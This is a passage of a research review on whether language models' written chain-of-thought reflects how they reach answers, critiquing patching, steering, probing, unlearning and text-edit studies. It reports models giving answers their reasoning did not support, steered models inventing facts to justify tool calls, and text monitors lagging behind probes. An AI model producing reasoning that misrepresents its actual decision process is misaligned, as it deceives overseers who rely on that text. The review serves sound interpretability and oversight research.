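Several problems make these numbers provisional. The heatmaps that show them cover only 20 prompts per model, and the averages have no margins of error. The entries for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, including the layers involved, which suggests a copying error. In six of the eleven models, including Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the index is positive even at the final layer, where patching the reasoning positions should not affect an answer produced at other positions. Perhaps the model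 predicts the answer from some of the patched positions. This could happen when the software cannot find the reasoning text, because it then uses the last few tokens of the prompt instead.

The control is also weak because both runs begin with the same question. Their hidden states at the question's positions are identical, so copying them changes nothing. Any harm from the random patches must therefore come from the few positions after the reasoning.

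Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not prove bypass, since the information may have moved to other positions before the patch. This is a good explanation for zeros at late layers, but less convincing for Qwen3-4B, which scored zero at every layer, including the earliest. There the random patches may have done as much harm as the reasoning patches, or the drops from both may have fallen below the floor.

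The most serious problem is that the models did not write the reasoning. On StrategyQA, it consisted of facts and other supporting material from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was only that sentence. The index never exceeded 0.01 on TruthfulQA, which the researchers describe as near-total bypass, but the sentence contained nothing that could have helped with the answer. On GSM8K, the dialogue model DialoGPT-large was given ready-made solutions, and its index ranged from 0 to 0.87 across 20 problems. The researchers describe the five zeros as consistent with post-hoc rationalization, but a model cannot rationalize an answer with text that someone else wrote. The method could still be useful with a model's own reasoning and a better control.

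### Patching reasoning into a direct answer

Researchers can also copy hidden activity from a run with reasoning into one without it. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, had Qwen2.5-0.5B write its own reasoning for 32 short word problems. They then copied the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, from the reasoning tokens into the position where the model was about to answer the same problem without reasoning.

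Copying a single head had no meaningful effect. Copying the most influential heads together made the model's predictions much more like those it makes after reasoning, whereas inserting random values did not. Copying those heads from reasoning about a different, randomly chosen problem had a similar but smaller effect. That reasoning contained the wrong numbers, so part of the effect must be more general than the solution to one problem. Dura and colleagues suggest that this part comes from a reusable pattern that supports reasoning, but the patch may just prepare the model to give a number.

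Turning off the selected heads reduced the number of correct answers after reasoning from 21 to 0, while turning off random heads reduced it to 12. Turning off the selected heads also reduced correct answers to bare sums such as 14 + 312 from 11 to 3, while turning off random heads made no difference. The selected heads therefore matter for arithmetic even without reasoning text, so their importance does not show that the model was using what the text said.

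### Adding and removing concepts

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list. With h as the hidden state and a as the list,

a = f(E·h + b)

h ≈ D·a + d

where training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and d, and f keeps most entries at zero. Each entry is called a feature. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as text about cultural heritage, so researchers often treat them as concepts. They can add or remove a concept by changing its entry.

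Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, added features from a run with a reasoning prompt to a run without one. On GSM8K problems, this raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable benefit in Pythia-70M. The reasoning prompt contained three worked examples, and the features came from its last token, before the model had written anything. The experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing worked examples rather than the effect of the model's own reasoning.

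Randomly chosen features often raised the probability more than the features that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each kind of prompt, so the fiftieth feature in one list may not represent the same concept as the fiftieth in the other. Copying values between the lists may have disturbed the model without transferring any particular concept.

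Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used the same autoencoder for both runs and removed concepts instead of adding them. In one run the model answers directly, and in the other it answers after its own reasoning text. At the answer position, the researchers find the features that are active in both runs. They subtract the contribution of these features from the hidden state in the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

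Δp = P(answer | h) − P(answer | h without the shared features)

Adding a concept tests whether it can push a model toward an answer. Removing one tests whether the answer depends on it. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed other features that were active only in the direct run. Averaged over layers, the drops for two of their five models were:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, shared features | Qwen3-8B, other features | Llama-3.1-8B, shared features | Llama-3.1-8B, other features |
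|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| LogiQA | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The Qwen3-8B results on OpenbookQA are convincing evidence that the shared features matter more, because there were about 50 features of each kind. The comparison is not fair for Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, because the direct run had on average 13 shared features but only 4 others, so the control could not remove as many. About 70% of the effect in that case also disappeared when the researchers left out features active on more than 90% of the questions. Those features probably reflect the multiple-choice format.

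A drop cannot exceed the answer's original probability, so a more confident model can score higher. This may explain some of the differences between tasks and between models. The drop also depends on the layer. Removing the shared features from Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA lowered the probability by 0.35 at layer 25, more than twice the average.

A high score does not show that the reasoning text influenced the answer. The direct run contains no reasoning text, so an intervention there cannot reveal the text's effect. If the question activates the concept of a pedestrian in both runs, and this concept leads to both the sentence and the braking, the score will be high even if the sentence has no effect on the braking. Removing the shared features from the run with reasoning had a similar effect on the answer, but the question could have activated those features as easily as the text. Wang and colleagues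 accurately describe their measure as a test of whether the two runs reuse the same causally important features, so it is closer to a test of whether an explanation matches the process behind a direct answer.

This kind of test may also be of little use for understanding the reasoning text. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to trace the shared concepts through Gemma-2-9B on a question about Chinese folk art. Some concepts with large effects never appeared in the reasoning text, and some of what the text said was not among the most active concepts.

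### Information that is present but unused

A model does not necessarily use information that a classifier can read from its hidden states. In one of Ananthula and Kumarappan's experiments, GPT-2 had to say whether Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, would accept a short proof. The researchers applied their extra training objective to the hidden states at a sentence of rationale in the input. A classifier could then read the correct verdict from those states every time, but the model's written verdict was correct only 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

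A classifier can also miss information that hidden states contain. In the toy task, the ordinarily trained model always wrote the correct claim, but a classifier applied to its rationale states did no better than chance. Ananthula and Kumarappan infer that these states contained little information about the claim. However, the classifier normally learns through the extra objective, which this model did not have, so it may never have learned to read the states. In the patching test, copying the states changed the claim in 31% of pairs, which suggests that they did contain some information about it.

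In another experiment, hidden states encoded correct information about a program while the words at the same positions described it wrongly. The researchers trained models to describe short programs in prose and to label properties such as running time. In models trained with the labeling objective, a classifier could predict these properties from the hidden states at the explanation with 98.6% accuracy. The prose was fluent but described other programs. For a program that sorts a list by repeatedly selecting the smallest item, the model wrote that it "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." Its explanations gave the correct running time in about 18% of cases, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

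The training data contained mismatched explanations, so the errors in the prose are unsurprising. Making the extra objective up to 10,000 times stronger did not correct them, because that objective rewards hidden states, not words. The experiment shows that hidden states can contain accurate information about a program while the words at the same positions describe a different program. The model can get that information from the program through attention.

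If a patch at reasoning positions changes the answer, the model was using the hidden states there, but those states may have held information that the text does not express. A model could even store an intermediate result at a row of dots. Editing the text as well would help show whether the words themselves matter.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

A researcher can also try to remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object to text edits because a model may still know what the researcher deleted. For example, a model might write "metal conducts heat well" and conclude that a metal spoon in hot soup warms up faster than a wooden one. Deleting the sentence does not make the model forget the fact.

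The model writes its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences. They then train a separate copy of the model to make one of these sentences less probable, while a penalty discourages changes to its other output. The training alters only one matrix in each feed-forward network, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge. It targets only content words, to preserve the model's general ability to write reasoning. Finally, the altered copy answers the question without any reasoning text.

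Under the stricter of two scores, a reasoning text counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. The softer score measures how much the probability of the original answer drops when the model unlearns a given sentence.

Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four sets of questions. Unlearning lowered the probability of the targeted sentences by 19% to 72% on average, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The share of texts that counted as faithful ranged from 22% for Phi-3 on StrategyQA to 71% for Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, this share exceeded the share of answers that changed when the researchers inserted a mistake into the text.

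Some of these changes are probably side effects. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, unlearning a sentence changed 3.9% of the answers to other questions from the same set. A text with five sentences has five chances to count as faithful. If the side effects were independent, five attempts would change an unrelated answer about 18% of the time. That is well below the 69% reported for this model and dataset, but not negligible.

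The researchers also had the altered models write new reasoning. A judge found that this reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that the unlearning had a deep effect. But they included only cases in which the model's answer had already changed both with and without reasoning, so the new reasoning would be expected to support a different answer.

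When unlearning does not change an answer, the method may have failed to erase the knowledge, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The test measures the effect of stored knowledge rather than the effect of the text in context. If a model loses the knowledge that metal conducts heat well, it may stop stating this fact and also stop choosing the metal spoon. This can happen whether the statement normally influences the choice or both come separately from the same knowledge, so the test cannot distinguish mediation from a common cause. Unlike a text edit, however, it can identify an accurate account of a decision the model made before it began to write.

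The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning text, as Zaman and Srivastava also note in their study of hints. Wang and colleagues impose the same condition. This condition excludes questions that the model gets right only after writing out its reasoning, where the text is most likely to matter. Tutek and colleagues also chose questions about facts because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic.

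In a study of 100 questions, participants rated how well a sentence supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that sentence.

Training a model to score higher on one kind of test often raises its score on the other. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), training for higher text-edit scores also raised unlearning scores in 40 of 48 cases. Training for higher unlearning scores raised text-edit scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenbookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Scores for individual questions match much less closely. In a small comparison by Wang and colleagues using Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, their shared-concept score had a rank correlation of 0.25 with unlearning and only about 0.10 with text edits. A model that passes one of these tests on a question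 may therefore fail another on the same question.

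## How shifts in hidden representations can create a false link

A *representational shift* is a change in hidden states that can alter a model's answers regardless of what the reasoning text contains. If the shift also alters the text, the text and answer will change together, and the text can look like the cause. The shift may exist before the model writes anything, or it may come from training on written reasoning or from the presence of extra text. Researchers' interventions can also cause shifts, but that is a problem with the tests rather than with models' normal behavior.

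### An answer that forms before the text

Let H be the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. If the model has already committed to an answer, the graph may be

X → H, H → C, H → Y

with no arrow from C to Y. This is the common-cause graph with the hidden state added.

Researchers look for early commitments with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from hidden states. Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. They recorded the hidden state h at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and computed

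w = mean(h when the model later answers yes) − mean(h when it later answers no)

The probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state points in the direction w. The researchers report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They also replaced the reasoning text, either with "..." or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

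| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by "..." | Answers changed by opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning text generally improved accuracy the most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task, for example, rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it wrote out its reasoning.

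Probes also work on some reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Their best probes predicted this choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks they used.

A successful probe alone proves little, because the hidden state can predict the answer even if it affects the answer only through the text. In the chain X → H → C → Y, for example, the hidden state H shapes the text C, which determines the answer Y. The probe may also detect a feature of the question that goes with one answer, such as a modern device in a sentence about an old war, before the model has drawn any conclusion from it. When Cox and colleagues tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUC on anachronisms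 exceeded 0.9, but pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction hardly changed the answers.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. (The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.) Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to predict Qwen's answer. At positions where Qwen had already begun to recommend walking, the second model detected this in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open-ended question, and in 11 of 16 when the question named the two options.

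#### Steering the hidden states

To find out whether an early state affects the answer, researchers *steer* it by adding a multiple of the probe's direction:

h′ = h + α·w

where α sets the strength. Cox and colleagues did this at every token after the prompt. For all five instruction-tuned models, steering along w changed more answers than steering equally hard in a random direction at right angles to it. The random directions also had an effect, which leveled off at around half of the answers. A model reduced to guessing between yes and no would change about that many.

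Esakkiraja and colleagues built their direction from runs with and without a tool call. At the strongest setting, with 100 examples per cell, steering changed the following shares of decisions:

| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered toward a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

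A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect does not come from disturbance alone.

The reasoning text often supported the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Two language models labeled how the steered responses differed from the originals, and their labels agreed for 161 responses in which steering had added a tool call. In 108 of these, the model invented facts or intentions to justify the call, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steering removed a tool call, the model more often hesitated at length or changed direction partway through.

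Cox and colleagues found more mixed results in a random sample of 200 texts that ended in a steered, wrong answer. A judge labeled 47 as valid arguments from false premises. In one such text from the study, a model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another 40 had true premises but an unsupported conclusion, 108 had neither true premises nor a valid argument, and the judge considered 5 sound. The researchers cite the false but coherent arguments as evidence that steering leaves reasoning ability intact. However, over half of the sample was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as steering grew stronger.

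These flip rates do not separate the two routes from H to the answer, because both teams kept steering while the model wrote its text and then its answer. The change may have reached the answer through the text, directly, or both ways. On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B at full strength changed 62% of decisions toward a tool call when the model reasoned first, but only 29% when it did not. The text may have amplified the shift, or the longer output may have given the steering more tokens to act on.

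Some of Cox and colleagues' examples suggest a direct effect. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. But steering at the answer token could produce this contradiction without any early commitment, as the researchers acknowledge.

A cleaner comparison would separate the direct and indirect effects of steering. A researcher would save one text written with steering and one written without it, then run the model on each text twice, once with the prompt's hidden states steered and once without, keeping steering off after the prompt. If the steered text changes the answer when the prompt is unsteered, the text carries some of the effect. Some of the effect also bypasses the text if steering the prompt changes the answer when the model is given the text written without steering.

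### Training that changes the representations

Learning to write explanations can improve a model's predictions even when it writes no explanation. Let T be training on written reasoning. Then

T → H, H → C, H → Y

and a model with this training will both write better reasoning and give better answers. Someone who compares it with an ordinary model may credit the text for an improvement that came from the training.

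A two-by-two design separates the two. The invented numbers below are success rates for a robot:

| | No text at test time | Text at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 60% | 62% |
| Trained with reasoning | 72% | 75% |

The usual comparison is between the bottom right and top left cells, which differ by 15 points. Of these, 12 come from training alone (72 − 60) and 2 from text alone (62 − 60). The remaining point is the interaction (75 − 72 − 62 + 60). For the robot trained with reasoning, writing the text adds only 3 points. The top right cell is hard to fill because a robot model without this training usually cannot write useful reasoning, so someone else has to supply it.

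Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, compared several ways to train robot models on reasoning such as plans, object locations and next movements. One model always wrote its reasoning before acting and succeeded on 90.8% of trials in LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. Another was trained on examples in which the reasoning was sometimes missing, so that it could act without writing any. When it wrote no reasoning, it succeeded on 89.4% of trials and ran about three times as fast as the first model.

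Two other versions suggest that learning to write reasoning matters more than seeing it during training. A model that first learned only to write reasoning, and afterward only to act, beat the standard model by 5.4 points without writing any reasoning at test time. A model that saw reasoning during training but did not learn to write it gained 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to better representations, which is plausible, but they measured success rates, not hidden states.

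In their tests on real robots, which involved more varied tasks, the same model did perform better with the written reasoning turned on. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The researchers suspect that the reasoning in LIBERO-90 varied so little that the model could memorize it.

Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, ran a closely matched comparison. Their robot models have a main network that processes images and writes text, and a smaller network that draws on the main network's hidden states to produce movements. They trained two versions on the same reasoning, with the same data and settings. In one version the movement network could attend to the current reasoning text, and in the other it could not. A third version had no training on reasoning. The success rates in percent were:

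| Test | No reasoning in training | Trained, movement ignores current text | Trained, movement uses current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes) | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.5 |
| LIBERO (standard scenes) | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| RoboMME (counting tasks) | 79.0 | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| RMBench (Press Button) | 7.7 | 74.3 | 73.3 |

In the usual comparison, reasoning text would appear to add 5.9 points on LIBERO-Plus, but 5.3 of those points remain when the movement network cannot use the text. The other 0.6 could be chance, since each version appears to come from a single training run and the reported margins reflect only variation across repeated evaluations. Lu and colleagues also found little benefit from the current text in a driving model.

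The last two rows need a different interpretation because the trained models in those tasks add each piece of text to a running list that they use later. Press Button requires the robot to remember how many times it has pressed, and only the list records this. The version without reasoning has no list, so its 7.7% reflects the loss of both training and memory. The text written at one moment does not help the movement at that moment, but it is probably essential to later movements. Testing only the current movement would wrongly suggest that the text has no effect.

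Related work on robots has reached similar conclusions about training. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models that benefit from written thoughts and can leave them out at test time. But *Aux-Think* (2025), a study of instruction-following navigation models, reports that actions depended heavily on reasoning written beforehand. In unfamiliar situations, errors in the reasoning made decisions worse. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that reasoning text can be harmful or decorative unless developers align it with how the model generates actions. The effect of training on hidden states therefore does not rule out an effect of the text, and the two may work in opposite directions.

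### Extra tokens and related words

Text can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to its argument. A reasoning text has an argument, but it also has a length and a vocabulary. If only the last two matter, the graph is

C(length, words) → H → Y

with no arrow from C(argument), where H now includes the hidden states at the positions of the text. The text does cause the answer in this case, and deleting it would change the answer. The false link is between the argument and the answer.

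*Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, isolate the effect of length. They add computation, but the dots are always the same, so they cannot pass on an intermediate result as a written number can. Filler therefore cannot replace a long chain of dependent steps.

The experimental results are mixed. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) cites 2024 work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which meaningless filler could replace reasoning steps on some artificial tasks. Lanham and colleagues found that filler dots did not help the assistant model they tested. Chen and colleagues gave their robot model empty "thinking tokens" during both training and testing, and its success rate fell by 3.8 points on average. Extra computation therefore explains some of the benefit of reasoning text in some settings, but it is a poor general explanation.

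#### Shuffled reasoning

Wang and Wei tested whether the words help even without the argument. One model wrote a reasoning text, and a model then read the text and answered the question. In between, the researchers rearranged the text. They used eight pairings of writer and reader models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with the same model in both roles in some of them. For one pairing, the accuracy in percent was:

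| What the second model read | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | MATH-Hard (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning text | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| All words in random order | 69.6 | 36.8 |
| Three-word pieces in random order | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5 | 70.8 |
| Original text | 84.2 | 72.3 |

The order of the sentences made almost no difference. On MMLU-Pro, even a random jumble of words gave 57% of the benefit of the original text. Wang and Wei measure how much of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences the three-word pieces recover:

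(78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 0.63

Three-word pieces recovered at least half of this gap for every pairing on MMLU-Pro, but some pairings needed five-word pieces on mathematics. Wang and Wei conclude that reasoning text helps mainly through its words and the short combinations they form, an effect they call local co-occurrence activation.

Several controls test simpler explanations. The researchers deleted sentences that announced the answer, which made up 3% to 11% of the words. In the pairing they report, accuracy did not change significantly on MMLU-Pro or a set of medical questions, and fell by about half a point on logic questions. Deleting progressively more from the end of the text lowered accuracy gradually, so the useful information was not all in the conclusion.

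They also removed words that the text shared with the correct option, which did little harm. Replacing those words with words from a wrong option did more harm, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6% to 8% of the time. They also removed references to the answer options and masked 30% or 50% of the concept words at random. None of these changes could account for the whole benefit of the text.

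The most informative control used Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic, which barely improved accuracy. Related words are therefore not enough, and something specific to the reasoning text must be helping.

The content of the argument may well survive when the text is broken up, because a three-word piece can preserve a claim and a jumble of words can preserve a result. In the example of the coin on a sea of mercury, the piece "very low viscosity" contains the claim that supported the hinted answer. Deleting announcements of the answer leaves such claims in place. The experiment also begins after a model has written the text. Order may matter a great deal while a model is working out each step from the previous one, even if another reader can later do without it. Wang and Wei limit their conclusion to the reading stage, and it should not be extended to the writing stage.

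To detect an effect of a text's mere presence, researchers need to reverse its argument while keeping its length and vocabulary nearly constant. Cox and colleagues came close to this by having GPT-5 reverse the reasoning through small edits, such as adding a negation, without stating the new answer. The reversed reasoning changed most answers about anachronisms, so the models must have responded to what the text said. It changed far fewer answers about social norms, which makes early commitment more plausible there.

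### The case that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, combines evidence of this kind into a general argument. The paper sets out three hypotheses (their labels have nothing to do with H for hidden states):

| Hypothesis | What mainly carries the reasoning | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hidden states | Changing hidden states alters reasoning even when the text is partial or absent |
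| H2 | The reasoning text | Changing the content of the text has the strongest effect on answers |
| H0 | The amount of computation | Equal amounts of other computation give most of the same benefit |

Wang argues that most experiments cannot separate these three things because asking for reasoning text changes them all at once. Wang proposes a design with six conditions: a baseline, a targeted change to the text, a control with a similar amount of irrelevant text, a targeted change to hidden states, a sham change to hidden states, and extra computation alone. The design is useful, particularly because it requires a control for each intervention and a prediction that could count against the researcher's preferred hypothesis.

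Wang concludes from the existing literature that H1 is the best default. Reasoning text often omits what influenced an answer, probes can detect answers before the text states them, and changes to hidden states can improve reasoning without any text. The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds to this evidence by copying hidden states from reasoning texts into prompts for direct answers on 25 tasks. Rotating a single hidden state per question made the model reason from the direct prompt with far fewer tokens than usual.

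Wang also ran experiments on three models, comparing the best available method of each kind under the same compute budget. Methods that change hidden states led by 1.9 points on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected set of school word problems. Text-based methods led by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where the setup made success depend on a written search plan. Methods that use more computation led by 3.4 points on competition mathematics, and no kind of method clearly led on programming.

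These comparisons are weak evidence about how models normally reason. A method can improve a model's answers by changing its hidden states even if the model usually relies on its written reasoning. The category of extra computation also includes self-consistency, in which a model samples several reasoning texts and takes the most common answer, so any advantage of that method could come partly from the text.

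In a more direct test on GSM8K-Platinum, the models did 4.9 points better when Wang corrupted the text but preserved the relevant hidden states than when Wang disabled those states but preserved the text. This seems to favor H1, but text can affect an answer only through hidden states, so disabling them may also block the text's influence. By Wang's definition, the relevant states may be spread over many layers and positions. If they include states that the model computed from the original text, preserving them also preserves the effect of that text. A fair test would preserve only the states from before the text began.

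Wang's probe results are also consistent with the text contributing to the answer. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K-Platinum, the AUC rose from 0.69 at the end of the prompt to 0.84 just before the answer. Information about the outcome therefore accumulated while the model worked through the problem, as it would if the written steps were helping. Wang does not claim that H1 holds for every task, and states that stronger effects from text than from matched changes to hidden states would count against H1.

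Even when a model leans toward an answer early, the later text can still determine its final answer. Cox and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on the anachronisms task, yet reasoning for the opposite answer changed most of the model's answers. They describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model can abandon it. An AUC close to 1 shows that the probe ranks questions well, but does not measure how firmly the model holds any one answer.

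The car-wash study includes a few cases where a model apparently abandoned its early answer. Qwen3-8B recommended driving in only 10 of 210 runs, 9 of them after extended thinking. Jo examined 6 of these 10, and in 5 the hidden states just before the answer still pointed to walking. The sample is tiny, and the method for interpreting the states is unreliable, but the result is consistent with the model leaning toward walking early and later overriding that lean.

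Larger experiments have located the point where an answer becomes stable. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning texts after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence often jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the text than the end. The researchers then changed 20% of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it.

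This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers made changes after the jump, they left the earlier solution intact for the model to use, but when they made changes before it, they removed everything that followed. They also kept only texts that had substantially raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, which excludes questions it could already answer. Still, the result is good evidence that text can matter before an answer settles and matter much less afterward.

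How early a model's final answer can be predicted from its hidden states depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with a monitor, a separate language model that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the final answer almost from the start, well before the monitor could. For DeepSeek-R1, the average rates at which probe and monitor improved differed by only 0.012 on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.417 on MMLU-Redux. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference on the harder questions was still 0.227, so predictions from the text and from the hidden states can improve at different rates even when questions are hard.

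## When the test changes the process it measures

An intervention can itself shift a model's representations. If editing the reasoning text makes the model rely on that text less, the test will find little dependence even if the model normally depends on the text heavily. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, reports evidence of this in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B.

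### One sum in five steps

The researchers had the model add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might manage it without writing anything, so the text could turn out to matter or not. They built 256 reasoning texts from a template based on the model's own style, with only the numbers differing. For 111 + 435, the text splits 435 into 400 + 30 + 5 and then goes through five steps:

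| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Summation 1 | 111 + 400 = 511 |
| Summation 2 | 511 + 30 = 541 |
| Summation 3 | 541 + 5 = 546 |
| Final 1 | So the sum is 546 |
| Final 2 | In final, output only "546" |

The first experiment changed a number that a step should depend on and recorded the number the model wrote next. For Summation 2, an edit might change the second 511 to 611, so that the text reads "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =". A model that adds the numbers in front of it will write 641. The edits had the expected effect 39.3% of the time on average across the five steps, but only 21.1% for Summation 2. At Final 1, the model just has to copy the sum it wrote immediately before, but it copied the edited sum in only about half of the cases and gave the original sum in the rest.

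Kang and colleagues conclude that in those other cases the model had determined its answer independently of the text. This conclusion may be premature, because the edit leaves "541 + 5" just before the altered sum, and the model could compute 546 from that.

A further test shows how much depends on such leftovers. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of Summation 1 and as the start of Summation 2. Changing only the first copy to 611 led the model to write 641 in 9.4% of cases, and changing only the second led it to do so in 21.1%. When both were changed, the model always wrote 641, even though the text then falsely stated that 111 + 400 = 611. The final answer showed a similar pattern. When the researchers changed only the last copy of the sum, the model always gave the user the original answer, but when they changed the last two copies, it gave the edited answer 99.2% of the time.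 The model therefore does use these numbers, at least when the copies agree, but someone who edited only one copy would have concluded that the step hardly mattered.

After a single edit, the model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the edited result, so it does not simply switch between using the text and ignoring it.

### What the model writes after an edit

In the second experiment, the researchers let the model continue after the error. They edited each text at 12 places, which produced 3,072 continuations. Two of the researchers labeled 60 continuations by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the full set.

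| Category | What the model does | Hand labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it: "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds a step that leads back to the right answer, such as turning 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
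| Override | Reasons from the error to 601, then gives the right answer, 901, anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labeled sample covers only five different additions. The researchers also adjusted Claude's instructions until its labels matched theirs in 57 of the 60 cases, so this agreement is not an independent check.

Kang and colleagues treat correction and follow-through as signs that the model is reasoning with the text, and recovery and override as signs that it is justifying an answer it already has. But correction is hard to interpret because the model could write the same "Wait" for two different reasons. It may have redone 112 + 100 and found that 812 was wrong, which would make the correction part of the calculation. Or its hidden states may already have contained the final answer, and 812 did not fit it. The continuation also follows text that the researchers altered, so it does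 not show how the model would have used the original.

In Lanham and colleagues' inserted-mistake test, correcting the mistake would count as unfaithful and following it would count as faithful, although the model may be using the text in both cases.

### How attention responds to an edit

The third experiment replaced hidden states instead of text. The researchers took the hidden state at the edited number from a run in which that number was correct and patched it into the original run, one layer at a time. For Summation 2, patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the edited sum, while patches in earlier and later layers mostly left the original sum unchanged.

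The late patches probably failed because the number had already reached other positions. To explain why the early patches failed, Kang and colleagues suggest that the first few layers check the number against the rest of the text, and that later layers rely on it less if it does not fit. A patch in the middle layers supplies a hidden state that has already passed this check in another run. But by then the hidden state may also contain other information, such as information that helps the model write the next sum, so the patch may be a bigger change than the text edit.

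The fourth experiment is more direct. An *attention pattern* is the set of weights that determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. The researchers recorded these patterns while the model processed 20 other additions, then forced the model to use them on the 256 edited texts. This fixes where each position gets its information but leaves the edited number in place. For Summation 2, the results were:

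| Attention | Model writes the edited sum |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Frozen to patterns from unedited texts | 73.3% |
| Frozen to patterns from edited texts | 14.7% |

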